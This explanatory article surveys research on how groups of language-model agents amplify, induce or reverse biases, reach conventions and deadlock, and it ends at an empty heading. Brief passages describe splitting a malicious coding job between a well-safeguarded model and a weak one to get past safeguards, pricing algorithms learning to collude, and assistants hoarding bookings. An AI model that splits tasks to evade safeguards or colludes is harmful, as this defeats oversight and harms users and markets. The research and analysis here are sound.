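# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems: how bias grows, groups deadlock and systems become unstable

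## How the behaviour of a group of AI agents arises from its members

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions or messages affect one another. It can range from two programs that check each other's work to a simulated society of thousands. Developers mostly test agents one at a time. A group whose members all pass these tests can still settle on a biased choice, stop making progress or become unstable, even if nobody has attacked it and no member has malfunctioned.

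### Agents and the links between them

An agent is an AI system that chooses its own actions. Today it is usually a large language model with instructions, a memory and a set of tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as working in a loop: it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The report does not count a program that answers one prompt and stops as an agent, because it has no such loop. Words like "plans" and "prefers" are shorthand for patterns in the output and do not imply understanding or intent.

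One setting matters in almost every experiment on these agents. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability and then draws one at random. The sampling temperature controls how random that draw is. A low value shifts probability towards the likeliest continuation, and near zero the model gives practically the same answer every time. Take a model that must answer with a single symbol, A or B, and that picks A with probability *p* at temperature 1. At temperature *T* the probability of A becomes

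*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

For *p* = 0.55, this gives 0.60 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.88 at *T* = 0.1. Changing *T* alone can therefore turn a barely noticeable preference into an obvious one, even before the agent interacts with any others.

Agents affect one another through links. A link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that two agents both read and write. The topology of a system is the pattern of who receives whose output, and a few arrangements turn up again and again:

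- In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output and passes on its own.
- In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise them, after which a vote or a judge settles the result.
- A central coordinator, or orchestrator, splits up a task, hands the pieces to worker agents and assembles what comes back.
- In an open population nobody assigns roles. The agents meet, react and remember, and the researcher watches what develops.

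The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats open populations separately from systems with assigned roles because they raise different research questions and need different evaluation methods. Even a system with fixed roles can drift. In a team of a planner, a critic and an executor, each model's output becomes part of the next one's input, and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out that the resulting feedback accumulates.

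*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists specialisation, parallel work and the chance for one agent to check another as reasons for using several agents. It adds that a group may reach solutions that no member could reach alone. The case for checking is weaker in a homogeneous group, where every agent runs the same model, because the checker may well share the error it is supposed to catch.

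Multi-agent systems are still fairly rare outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations run many agents but seldom connect them by design. The main exception is coding tools, in which a lead agent starts worker agents for parts of a job. In customer service, a router may pass a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original context, which leaves little room for group effects. Agents that serve different employees do interact through shared documents, calendars and code, although no one set out to build a multi-agent system. The consultation covered a selection of firms, so it gives an impression of the market rather than a measure of how common these systems are. Because they appear to be rare in practice, most evidence about groups of agents comes from experiments and simulations.

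### What makes a behaviour emergent

Emergent behaviour, in a modest sense, is a pattern in a group that comes from interaction between its members and that testing one agent alone could not reveal. Someone who knows all the rules can still see the pattern form by running the system. This is close to the "weak emergence" that Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, proposes as an account of how complexity science uses the word. He illustrates it with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each follow a simple rule. Emergence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* (2002) calls "a notorious philosophical term of art", also has a stronger sense. In its strongest sense it refers to properties of a whole that no amount of knowledge about the parts could explain, but describing AI agents does not require that sense.

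The classic case is a model of housing segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Members of two equally large groups occupy squares on a grid, with some squares left empty. If the share of a member's immediate neighbours who belong to its own group falls below a threshold, it moves to an empty square where the share is high enough. With a threshold below roughly a third, the population stays mixed. Above that, it sorts itself into separate blocks, even though no member wants segregation. Examining any single member would reveal only a mild preference, and one with a threshold of 40% would be content to live in a local minority. The blocks form because each move changes both the neighbourhood the member leaves and the one it joins. A departure can push a former neighbour below the threshold, so that neighbour leaves too, and so on.

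Some striking group results are not emergent in this sense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations". Their example of accumulation is a hacking experiment in which Jones and colleagues split malicious jobs between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weak model with few. When the job was to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination succeeded 43% of the time. This is about what one would expect from combining one model's skill with the other's weaker safeguards.

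### A weak bias and a large vote

Voting is also a form of accumulation, and it can have a surprisingly large effect on its own. Suppose each agent in a group must choose between two equally good options, A and B, and picks A with probability 0.55. This is an individual bias, a preference among equivalent options that an agent shows before interacting with anyone. The agents do not communicate, and the group adopts whatever the majority picks.

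With three agents, all three pick A with probability 0.55³ ≈ 0.166, and exactly two pick A with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.408. The majority therefore picks A about 57% of the time, only slightly more than the 55% for a single agent. For any odd number of agents *n*, the probability that the majority picks A is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(*n*−*k*) over every *k* larger than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of *n*.

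| Number of agents | Probability that the majority picks A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

The bias grows with the size of the group because A's average lead over B grows faster than the random scatter around it. On average A leads by a tenth of the votes, which is about 10 votes in a group of 101 and 100 in a group of 1,001. The scatter grows only with the square root of the group's size, from about 10 votes in the smaller group to 32 in the larger. Chance can therefore cancel the lead fairly often with 101 agents, but almost never with 1,001.

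This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem, which people usually present as good news. If A is the right answer and each juror is right slightly more often than not, a large jury is nearly always right. The same arithmetic applies when A is merely the option a model leans slightly towards, such as the first on a list, and the vote then turns that slight bias into a near-certainty. The agents have not interacted, and anyone who knew the 0.55 and the number of agents could have predicted the result.

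Interaction between agents can reduce a group's bias or create one. If all the other agents copy the first to speak, that agent's vote decides all 101 and A wins only 55% of the time, less often than under independent voting. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites research in which populations of language-model agents, with no one in charge, converged on shared conventions and showed a collective bias even where single agents had shown none. A collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than the others. A formula based only on individual bias and group size could not predict that result, because it gives exactly 50% for unbiased agents.

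### Ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, give the most widely used classification of what can go wrong when AI agents interact. They distinguish three failure modes by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. A vision model described each road scene to both. Versions without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two trained models failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that good training for one setting can make an agent a worse partner in another. It doesn't measure how often this would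 happen on a real road, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals where some alternative would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In their hypothetical example, an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If enough assistants do this, nobody can get a table, even though each assistant serves its own user faithfully.

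Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors and by 9% across non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues read these figures as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusion. Such algorithms are much simpler than today's agents, but they show that a system can learn to collude without its developers intending it.

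Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors behind these failures, which they regard as largely independent of the agents' goals. Their descriptions can be used to sort the factors by whether anyone intends harm, although Hammond and colleagues do not do this themselves.

| Risk factor | What it covers | Does it need an attacker or a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | No: a lack of time to communicate is enough, though bluffing needs a rival |
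| Network effects | Small changes in agents or links alter the whole group; errors spread, and copies of a model fail together | No |
| Selection pressures | Training and user choice favour some behaviours over others | No, though the favoured behaviour may be deceptive or aggressive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another, which can create feedback loops, cycles or chaos | No |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Usually a rival, though a rigid commitment can also misfire |
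| Emergent agency | A collection of harmless parts acquires goals or abilities that no part has | No |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes of attack | Yes, an attacker |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. *Agentic Microphysics* objects that a catalogue of such dynamics cannot determine which rules of interaction, or which mix of agents, are enough to produce a given failure. This objection seems right, because "network effects" covers a family of mechanisms, and a designer who wants to prevent a failure needs to know which mechanism causes it.

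Many problems in groups of AI agents arise without attackers or deceivers. A group can magnify bias, turning small preferences or errors into a settled result. It can deadlock, making no progress even though each agent acts as designed. It can also become unstable when demand surges beyond the capacity of a shared resource, or when the agents' reactions to one another reinforce each other.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

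Part of the difficulty is that a bias too small to notice in one agent can still decide a group's vote. A tester needs about 780 trials to tell an agent that picks A 55% of the time from one that picks it 50% of the time, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). A check with 20 trials would most likely miss this bias, yet a vote among 1,001 agents with it would still go to A almost every time.

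More trials would not help in the ambulance case, because each driving model followed the rules it had learned and would have passed a test on them. The failure came from pairing the two models. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. It counts a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a list of dangerous ones. It constructs two agents, one that never makes any request and another that halts harmlessly on every input when it is alone. Each is safe in isolation, but the pair is unsafe, so the second agent must make the dangerous request when paired with the first. The proof does not show how often agents in use would form such a pair.

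*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a group's dynamics cannot be predicted from safety tests of single agents. This is true where agents respond to one another, because a test of one agent contains no responses from the others. But the claim is too broad in general, since the vote among independent agents follows directly from a single agent's 0.55.

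Interaction does not cause every failure in a group of agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on the security of multi-agent systems, divides failures into three kinds: those a single agent would have had anyway, those that interaction makes worse, and those that occur only because of interaction. Telling the first two kinds apart requires a matched run with one agent, and the survey counts 21 works that evaluate at least one of these two kinds. The third kind has no single-agent version, so experimenters have to keep the group whole and change the link under study.

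## How a population of agents settles on a biased convention

Agents that react to each other's choices can create a new bias, whereas a vote among agents that ignore one another can magnify an existing bias but not create one. The clearest evidence comes from the naming game, a laboratory model of how a group agrees on a name for something when nobody has the authority to pick it.

### The naming game

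Researchers first studied the game with simple programs. Each program keeps a list of names for the same object, and all the lists start empty. At each meeting, a speaker and a listener are picked at random. The speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has this name, both programs delete all their other names. If it doesn't, the listener adds the name to its list. No program sees the whole group, yet after enough meetings they all use one name. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that the number of meetings needed grows with *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of programs. The rules treat all names alike, so each is equally likely to become the shared name.

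Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the programs with language models. In their standard set-up, 24 agents running the same model play as follows:

1. Chance picks two agents from the population.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five interactions. The record gives the agent's own letter, its partner's letter and the points it scored. At the start it is empty.
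3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, dropping the oldest entry once there are more than five, and chance picks the next pair.

The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group. The model must also state its choice before its reasons, so that the wording of an explanation cannot influence the choice.

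Populations of all four models tested reached a consensus in which every agent kept producing the same letter. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (both from Meta) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from Anthropic) did so by population round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later work, a population round is *N* interactions, or two per agent on average, which would make 15 rounds about 30 interactions per agent. Llama 3 also reached consensus in populations of 200 agents and with all 26 letters to choose from.

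### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Although the rules favour no letter, some letters became the convention far more often than others. The order of the list cannot be the reason, because each agent saw a freshly shuffled list at every interaction. In some cases the agents were individually biased. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their first choice was overwhelmingly A, and the populations settled on A.

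More surprisingly, a population can favour one convention even when its agents have no detectable bias of their own. Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded thousands of first choices by agents with an empty memory. None of the four models' choices differed significantly from an even split. The team then ran 40 populations of each model. The populations settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama results are far beyond what chance would produce, but the Claude result is weak evidence by itself, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

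Even if the test missed a slight individual bias, majority voting alone would not explain these results. Llama 3.1 agents opened with M 50.8% of the time, and if 25 such agents voted independently, M would win a majority only about 53% of the time. Llama 3 agents leaned slightly against M, opening with it 48.7% of the time, but M still won every run.

The bias appears once agents have a history to respond to. For Llama 3.1, Flint Ashery and colleagues traced it through the first three interactions:

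- In the first interaction the agent has no memory and chooses M 50.8% of the time.
- In the second, an agent that matched its partner repeats its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Averaged over the possible histories, M stands at 48.7%, which is still statistically even.
- By the third, M has risen to 56.3%. Much of the difference comes from agents that have failed twice. An agent that played M and then Q, and met the opposite letter each time, goes back to M with probability 0.848. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q and then M, goes back to Q with probability only 0.451.

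If the agent treated the two letters alike, the last two numbers would be equal. A test of first choices can't detect the difference, because it only matters after two failures. From the third interaction on, the process reinforces itself. M is now a little more common, so an agent that plays M is more likely to find a match, and agents nearly always repeat a choice that matched.

The effect appears with more than one pair of names and more than one prompt. Llama 3 populations settled on X over Y, and on Alice over Bob, in 40 of 40 runs each, although their 24 to 16 split between F and J is well within chance. They also showed a collective bias when the names were random six-character strings, and when the rules were rewritten as a narrative or as bullet points. The tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant doesn't seem to be the cause. The raw version of Llama 3.1 chose two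 random strings almost equally often at first, but one of them had reached 63% by the second interaction.

### What it takes to overturn a convention

A few committed agents may be able to replace a group's established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations in which every agent agreed on one letter and had nothing else in its memory. They then added committed agents, which always played the other letter. With too few committed agents, the population ended up in a mixed state. Above a certain number, called the critical mass, all the other agents switched to the other letter.

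| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the Llama models, M usually won and was also harder to overturn than the other letter. With Llama 2, the group needed to overturn M was a majority, at two thirds of the population. In Claude, which had the weakest preference for M, the two letters were equally easy to overturn. The Llama 3 row isn't directly comparable with the others, because those agents remembered three interactions instead of five and the team ran each test only three times.

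The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a population in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents, even though every agent's memory contained only successful matches on Q. Populations that started on M stayed there, apart from small fluctuations. Populations of the other three models kept whichever letter they started with.

The critical mass needed to overturn a convention was about 25% in experiments with people and anywhere from 10% to 40% in theoretical models. It also varies between language models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar naming game on smaller open models, with committed groups making up between 10% and 40% of the population. The smallest group that overturned the convention in at least half the runs was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. For another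 two models, even 40% was not enough.

### Amplified, induced and reversed biases

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the original team and the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras studied what happens as the group grows. They used the same game with two words at a time, drawn from eleven pairs with social meaning, such as {man, woman}. They tested four models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, Phi-4 from Microsoft and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family. The words are only labels in this game, so a population that settles on "African" over "White" has agreed on a token to exchange and expressed no opinion about people.

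With 24 agents, the group departed from its members' first choices in three ways:

- Interaction amplified a bias when the group chose the word its members already favoured, but did so more consistently than they did. Llama and GPT-4o populations did this with {American, Mexican}, settling on "Mexican".
- It induced a bias when neutral agents formed a group with a clear preference, as both models did with {White, African}. An agent counted as neutral only if its first choices were within about one percentage point of an even split.
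- It reversed a bias when the group settled on the word its members had disfavoured. Agents of both models opened with "straight" more often than "gay", and their populations moved to "gay".

In the classical naming game, if the programs have a fixed leaning towards one name, the group exaggerates it. Flint and colleagues know of no standard version in which the group develops a bias its members lack or reverses one they have. They attribute this difference from language-model groups to memory, because a language model's leaning changes with its recent history and a classical program's does not.

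The direction of the bias depends on the model. For the pair {her, his}, agents of all four models started from nearly identical preferences, yet the Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and the GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his". Nobody could have predicted this split from the agents' first choices alone. Across the word pairs, Llama populations were the most extreme and almost always settled on the same word of each pair, whereas GPT-4o populations showed only mild effects at this population size.

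### Why larger groups are more predictable

For every model and pair of words, a larger group meant a more one-sided outcome. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" show the pattern:

| Group size | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (to three figures) |

(The preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), gives 62.6% for the group of three and the same values for the others.)

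As in an independent vote, luck matters less in a large group. If agents open with either word at random, the share that opens with "African" will typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but by only 0.5 in a group of 10,000. In a small group, one word can therefore gain a clear lead by chance, fill most agents' memories within a few rounds and become the convention before other influences take effect. A large group stays mixed for longer because neither word gets such a lead, and this gives small asymmetries in how agents respond to their histories time to push the whole population the same way. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between consensus by systematic bias and by random sampling, and also finds that larger populations suppress the random part.

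The time to reach consensus also changes with group size. Small groups settle on either word within a few rounds. In medium-sized groups, some runs still settle early while others stay mixed for a long time, and the most common time to consensus grows with the logarithm of group size. As groups grow further, runs that end on the less favoured word take increasingly long compared with the rest, until they stop occurring.

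This also explains how a bias can reverse as a group grows. Individual Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay". In groups of up to five, the first few choices largely decide the outcome, and they lean towards "straight". In groups of six or more, the agents' responses to history outweigh those first choices and the group moves to "gay", so a test with only four or five agents would miss the reversal.

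### The mean-field equation

Flint and colleagues describe a very large population with a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and follows only the share of agents in each state. A state here is one possible content of an agent's memory. With two words and up to five remembered interactions there are 1,365 of them. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents in state *k*, it changes according to

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

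The first term represents agents leaving state *k*, since every interaction rewrites the memory, and the second represents agents entering it. An agent in state *i* meets one in state *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent ends up in state *k*. *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) depends only on how likely the model is to choose each word with a given memory.

A simplified case shows how the equation works. Suppose Llama 3.1 agents remembered only one interaction and always responded as they did in their second interaction in the Q and M experiment. There are then four possible memories. Let *m* be the share of choices that are M. A pair of agents both play M with probability *m*² and both play Q with probability (1 − *m*)², and each of the two mismatches has probability *m*(1 − *m*). The measured chance of playing M next is 0.990 after a match on M and 0.003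 after a match on Q. After a mismatch it is 0.951 for an agent that played Q and 0.005 for one that played M. Adding these up and subtracting the current share gives

d*m*/d*t* = 0.990*m*² + 0.003(1 − *m*)² + 0.956*m*(1 − *m*) − *m* = 0.003 − 0.05*m* + 0.037*m*².

At *m* = 0.508, where the real agents started, the right-hand side is negative, so M loses ground until *m* falls to about 0.06, where the right-hand side is zero. The simplified population would therefore settle almost entirely on Q. Yet the real populations, with a memory of five, chose M in all 40 runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues also warn that a forecast from the second round would pick the wrong letter.

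A point where the right-hand side is zero for every state is a fixed point, and a population exactly there stays there. Full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only that word is certain to repeat it. Whether the agreement lasts in practice depends on what happens when a few agents stray. If their number shrinks, the fixed point is stable, and if it grows, the fixed point is unstable. A number called the largest eigenvalue is negative for a stable fixed point and positive for an unstable one. In the preprint by Flint and colleagues, its value for Llama with {straight, gay} is +0.255 for agreement on "straight" and −0.060 for agreement on "gay". A large population would drift away from the first agreement and return to the second. The spontaneous switch from Q to M in Llama 3.1 also looks like a population leaving an unstable agreement.

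In many other cases both agreements are stable, and the outcome depends on where the population starts. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. All agents start with an empty memory, so a very large population always follows the same path to the same agreement. A smaller one fluctuates around that path and may cross into the other basin.

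The basins may explain why the group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies so much. For Llama with {short, tall}, two agents are enough, while for Qwen with {Black, White}, where both agreements are stable, the outcome remains partly random up to about 10,000 agents. If the population's path runs close to the ridge between basins, a small random fluctuation can push it across, so the outcome is certain only in a very large group, where fluctuations are smaller. If the path runs far from the ridge, or one of the agreements is unstable, a small group is enough. Flint and colleagues measured the thresholds in simulations and didn't derive them from the equation, so this explanation is a plausible reading of their theory, but they didn't prove it.

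A few populations never agreed. In large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", both agreements are unstable, and the population remains mixed.

### How far the results carry over

Flint and colleagues simulated the largest populations, of up to a million agents, instead of running live language models. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the two words for every possible memory, and the simulated agents drew their choices from these stored values. Two checks suggest that this shortcut is sound. For Phi-4 agents with a memory of three interactions, the researchers compared the stored values with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three. Live populations in three combinations of model and word pair also closely matched the simulated ones.

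The shortcut also limits what the results show about testing. The researchers simulated the group from stored values, which they collected by questioning one model at a time. This conflicts with Quadir's claim, in a statement from City St George's, University of London, that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal such outcomes. Tests of a single agent miss the collective bias when they look only at its first choice, but a tester who also recorded its responses to every possible history could simulate the group in the same way. This is feasible with two words and five remembered interactions, but it would not be for an agent that reads long documents and writes free text.

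Each population in these experiments consisted of copies of a single model, so the results do not show whether mixing models would weaken a collective bias. Any agent could also meet any other, which is rarely true in a working system. Two later studies place agents on networks where they meet only their neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the stored probabilities of the same four models, and *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses networks of 16 agents with memories of different lengths. Agents in the main experiments exchanged only single words. When Flint and colleagues let them add a short justification, induced biases still appeared and grew with group size, but the team has not yet fully tested whether reversals still occur.

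All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and results vary so much between models that there is little basis for assuming newer ones would favour the same words or tip at the same sizes. "Bias" here means a gap between what agents choose alone and what the group chooses. Flint and colleagues state that it does not correspond to a departure from human values. The experiments show that a group can drift towards an arbitrary option, but they do not show drift towards harmful ones.

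### Are the models recalling a known game?

Language models learn from scientific papers, which have discussed the naming game for decades. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the first experiment may therefore show nothing new. An observer would be unable to distinguish agents that work out a convention for themselves from agents that reproduce what they learned about coordination games in training.

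Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models could recognise the game by showing the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asking what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge on one option. The models did not identify the naming game itself. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes agents discard other names after a match, as the classical programs do, which would make convergence trivial.

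Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend this deletion rule as a standard part of the game and say that it cannot explain the collective bias because it treats all names alike. The later experiment supports this more strongly, because its populations still converge with a bias even though its published rules include no such deletion and only drop the oldest interaction from memory.

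Flint Ashery and colleagues answer the main criticism by pointing out that the models seem to have recognised a different game from the one they were playing. They asked eight models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. Sticking to the first successful choice works well in a two-player game, but in a population it would prevent agreement because different pairs would keep using different names. The agents reached agreement because they switched after failures instead of sticking rigidly to their first successful choice.

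The reply also argues that agents following a memorised script would have ignored the committed minorities. This is less convincing, because an agent that has learned from textbooks to follow its recent partners would also give way to a persistent minority. The spontaneous switch in Llama 3.1 is harder to explain as recall. The textbook strategy, which the models also gave in their own answers, is to repeat a choice that keeps succeeding, yet these agents abandoned a letter that had never failed.

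Barrie and Törnberg's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that conventions arise spontaneously. A model that had learned about coordination from its training data would be expected to reach roughly this kind of consensus, so the result is little evidence that such models could coordinate in an unfamiliar situation. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination from training data is a problem for this kind of research. The objection is much weaker against the finding of collective bias. Learning that players tend to converge wouldn't determine whether agents converge on Q or M, and four models presumably trained on much of the same literature split evenly between "her" and "his". Even if every response came from training data, a developer would still need to know that the group's choice differs from the agents' first choices.

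Bin Tareaf tested part of the dispute independently, with 24 agents, ten names and twelve open models. Ten of the models formed conventions, largely because the agents already favoured the same names and had little to negotiate. However, his agents all saw the names in the same order, unlike those of Flint Ashery and colleagues, and they did negotiate once they lost this easy cue. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent in eight of the models, seven still reached agreement every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed in one run out of three.

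He also found that trivial changes to the prompt could decide whether a convention formed at all. Phi-3 populations reached one in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. Populations of a small version of Llama 3.1 never formed a convention under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agent as self-interested. A developer who measured a group's bias under one prompt would have to measure it again after rewording the prompt.

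## How conformity turns a weak bias into a group decision

In the naming game an agent meets one partner at a time, but in a multi-agent debate it sees the answers of all or much of the group before answering again, so a slight lead for one option can influence everyone at once. How far the lead grows depends on conformity, which is how strongly the choices an agent sees others make affect its own next choice.

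The agents first answer alone. In each later round they all see the others' latest answers, often with reasons, and revise their own at the same time. The number of rounds is usually fixed in advance.

Researchers introduced debate among language models to make their answers more accurate. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, credits Du and colleagues (2023) with showing that debate can improve the models' reasoning, and then studies what debate does when the agents share a bias.

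### The spin model

Okawa's explanation uses spin models, which physicists developed to describe how atoms in a magnet line up. Suppose each agent chooses either option A, recorded as +1, or option B, recorded as −1, and let *m*(*t*) be the group's average choice in round *t*. The share of agents choosing A is then (1 + *m*)/2, so *m* = 0 means an even split and *m* = 1 means full agreement on A.

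Three more quantities determine what an agent does next. *J* is its conformity, *h* is its individual bias (positive if it favours A), and *T* is the sampling temperature. The model gives each choice a cost, which is −(*J m* + *h*) for A and +(*J m* + *h*) for B. A choice is therefore cheap if it agrees with the group and with the agent's own bias. The probability of a choice is proportional to e^(−cost/*T*), which gives

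*P*(A) = e^((*Jm*+*h*)/*T*) / (e^((*Jm*+*h*)/*T*) + e^(−(*Jm*+*h*)/*T*)).

The agent's expected choice is *P*(A) − *P*(B). This difference equals the hyperbolic tangent of (*Jm* + *h*)/*T*, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a very large group the average matches the expectation, so

*m*(*t*+1) = tanh[(*J m*(*t*) + *h*)/*T*].

Dividing by *T* is exact for an agent that answers with a single symbol, because sampling temperature works this way. The main assumption is that the group's influence grows in proportion to its lead, regardless of who the other agents are or what reasons they give.

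For small *x*, tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, so near an even split the equation becomes *m*(*t*+1) ≈ (*J*/*T*) *m*(*t*) + *h*/*T*. Each round multiplies the existing lead by *J*/*T* and adds *h*/*T* from the agents' own bias. If *J*/*T* is above 1, the lead grows until nearly everyone agrees. If it is below 1, a weak bias produces a lead that levels off at about *h*/(*T* − *J*).

Take *J* = 1, *h* = 0.05 and a group that starts at *m*(0) = 0, so that in round 1 the agents follow only their own bias:

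| Round | *m* at *T* = 0.5 | Share choosing A | *m* at *T* = 2 | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.025 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 65% | 0.037 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.044 | 52.2% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 93% | 0.047 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.048 | 52.4% |
| Final level | 0.97 | 98% | 0.050 | 52.5% |

At the lower temperature, a 55% leaning grows to near-unanimity within five rounds. Conformity causes all of the increase after round 1, since with *J* = 0 the group would stay at 55%.

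### Why small groups blur the threshold

Debates typically involve three to ten agents, and chance matters in groups this small. Okawa accounts for this by adding a random term to the equation. The term shrinks with the square root of the number of agents each one sees. With this term, consensus weakens gradually as the temperature rises, with no sudden change at *J*/*T* = 1.

Chance can also send a group to the wrong side. At *T* = 0.5 the equation has a second stable state, in which about 97% of agents choose B. A group ends up there if *m* falls below about −0.10, meaning that fewer than 45% of agents choose A. With ten agents who each pick A 55% of the time, four or fewer pick it in about 26% of first rounds, and under the equation the group then moves towards B. With 1,001 agents this practically never happens. As in the naming game, a larger group is more likely to end up with the option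 that its members' shared tendencies favour.

### Portfolios and judges

Okawa first tested the idea on two realistic tasks. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents acted as a panel of financial advisers, and each proposed how to invest $10,000. They then saw one another's portfolios and revised their own, over seven rounds in all. Okawa measured bias as the share of money in American assets. In the other task, six agents judged 148 pairs of chatbot answers, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The judges were either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, and the bias was a preference for answers from their own model.

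At a temperature of 0.1, the bias in the first round became a consensus within one or two further rounds. The investors concentrated on American assets and the GPT-3.5 judges on GPT-3.5's answers. Groups at higher temperatures resisted their initial bias better, but they could still be strongly biased. In a later version of the experiment, in which agents remembered only the previous round, the bias score at a temperature of 1.5 was still about 0.92 for the portfolios and about 0.89 for the judges, out of a maximum of 1.

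Okawa also reports that low temperatures made the groups perform worse. The evidence is more convincing for the judges, whose accuracy was measured against human ratings, than for the investors, whose returns covered only about five weeks. Bias is harder to identify in GPT-4 judges that favour GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 judges that favour GPT-3.5, because people may prefer GPT-4's answers too.

### How well the model fits

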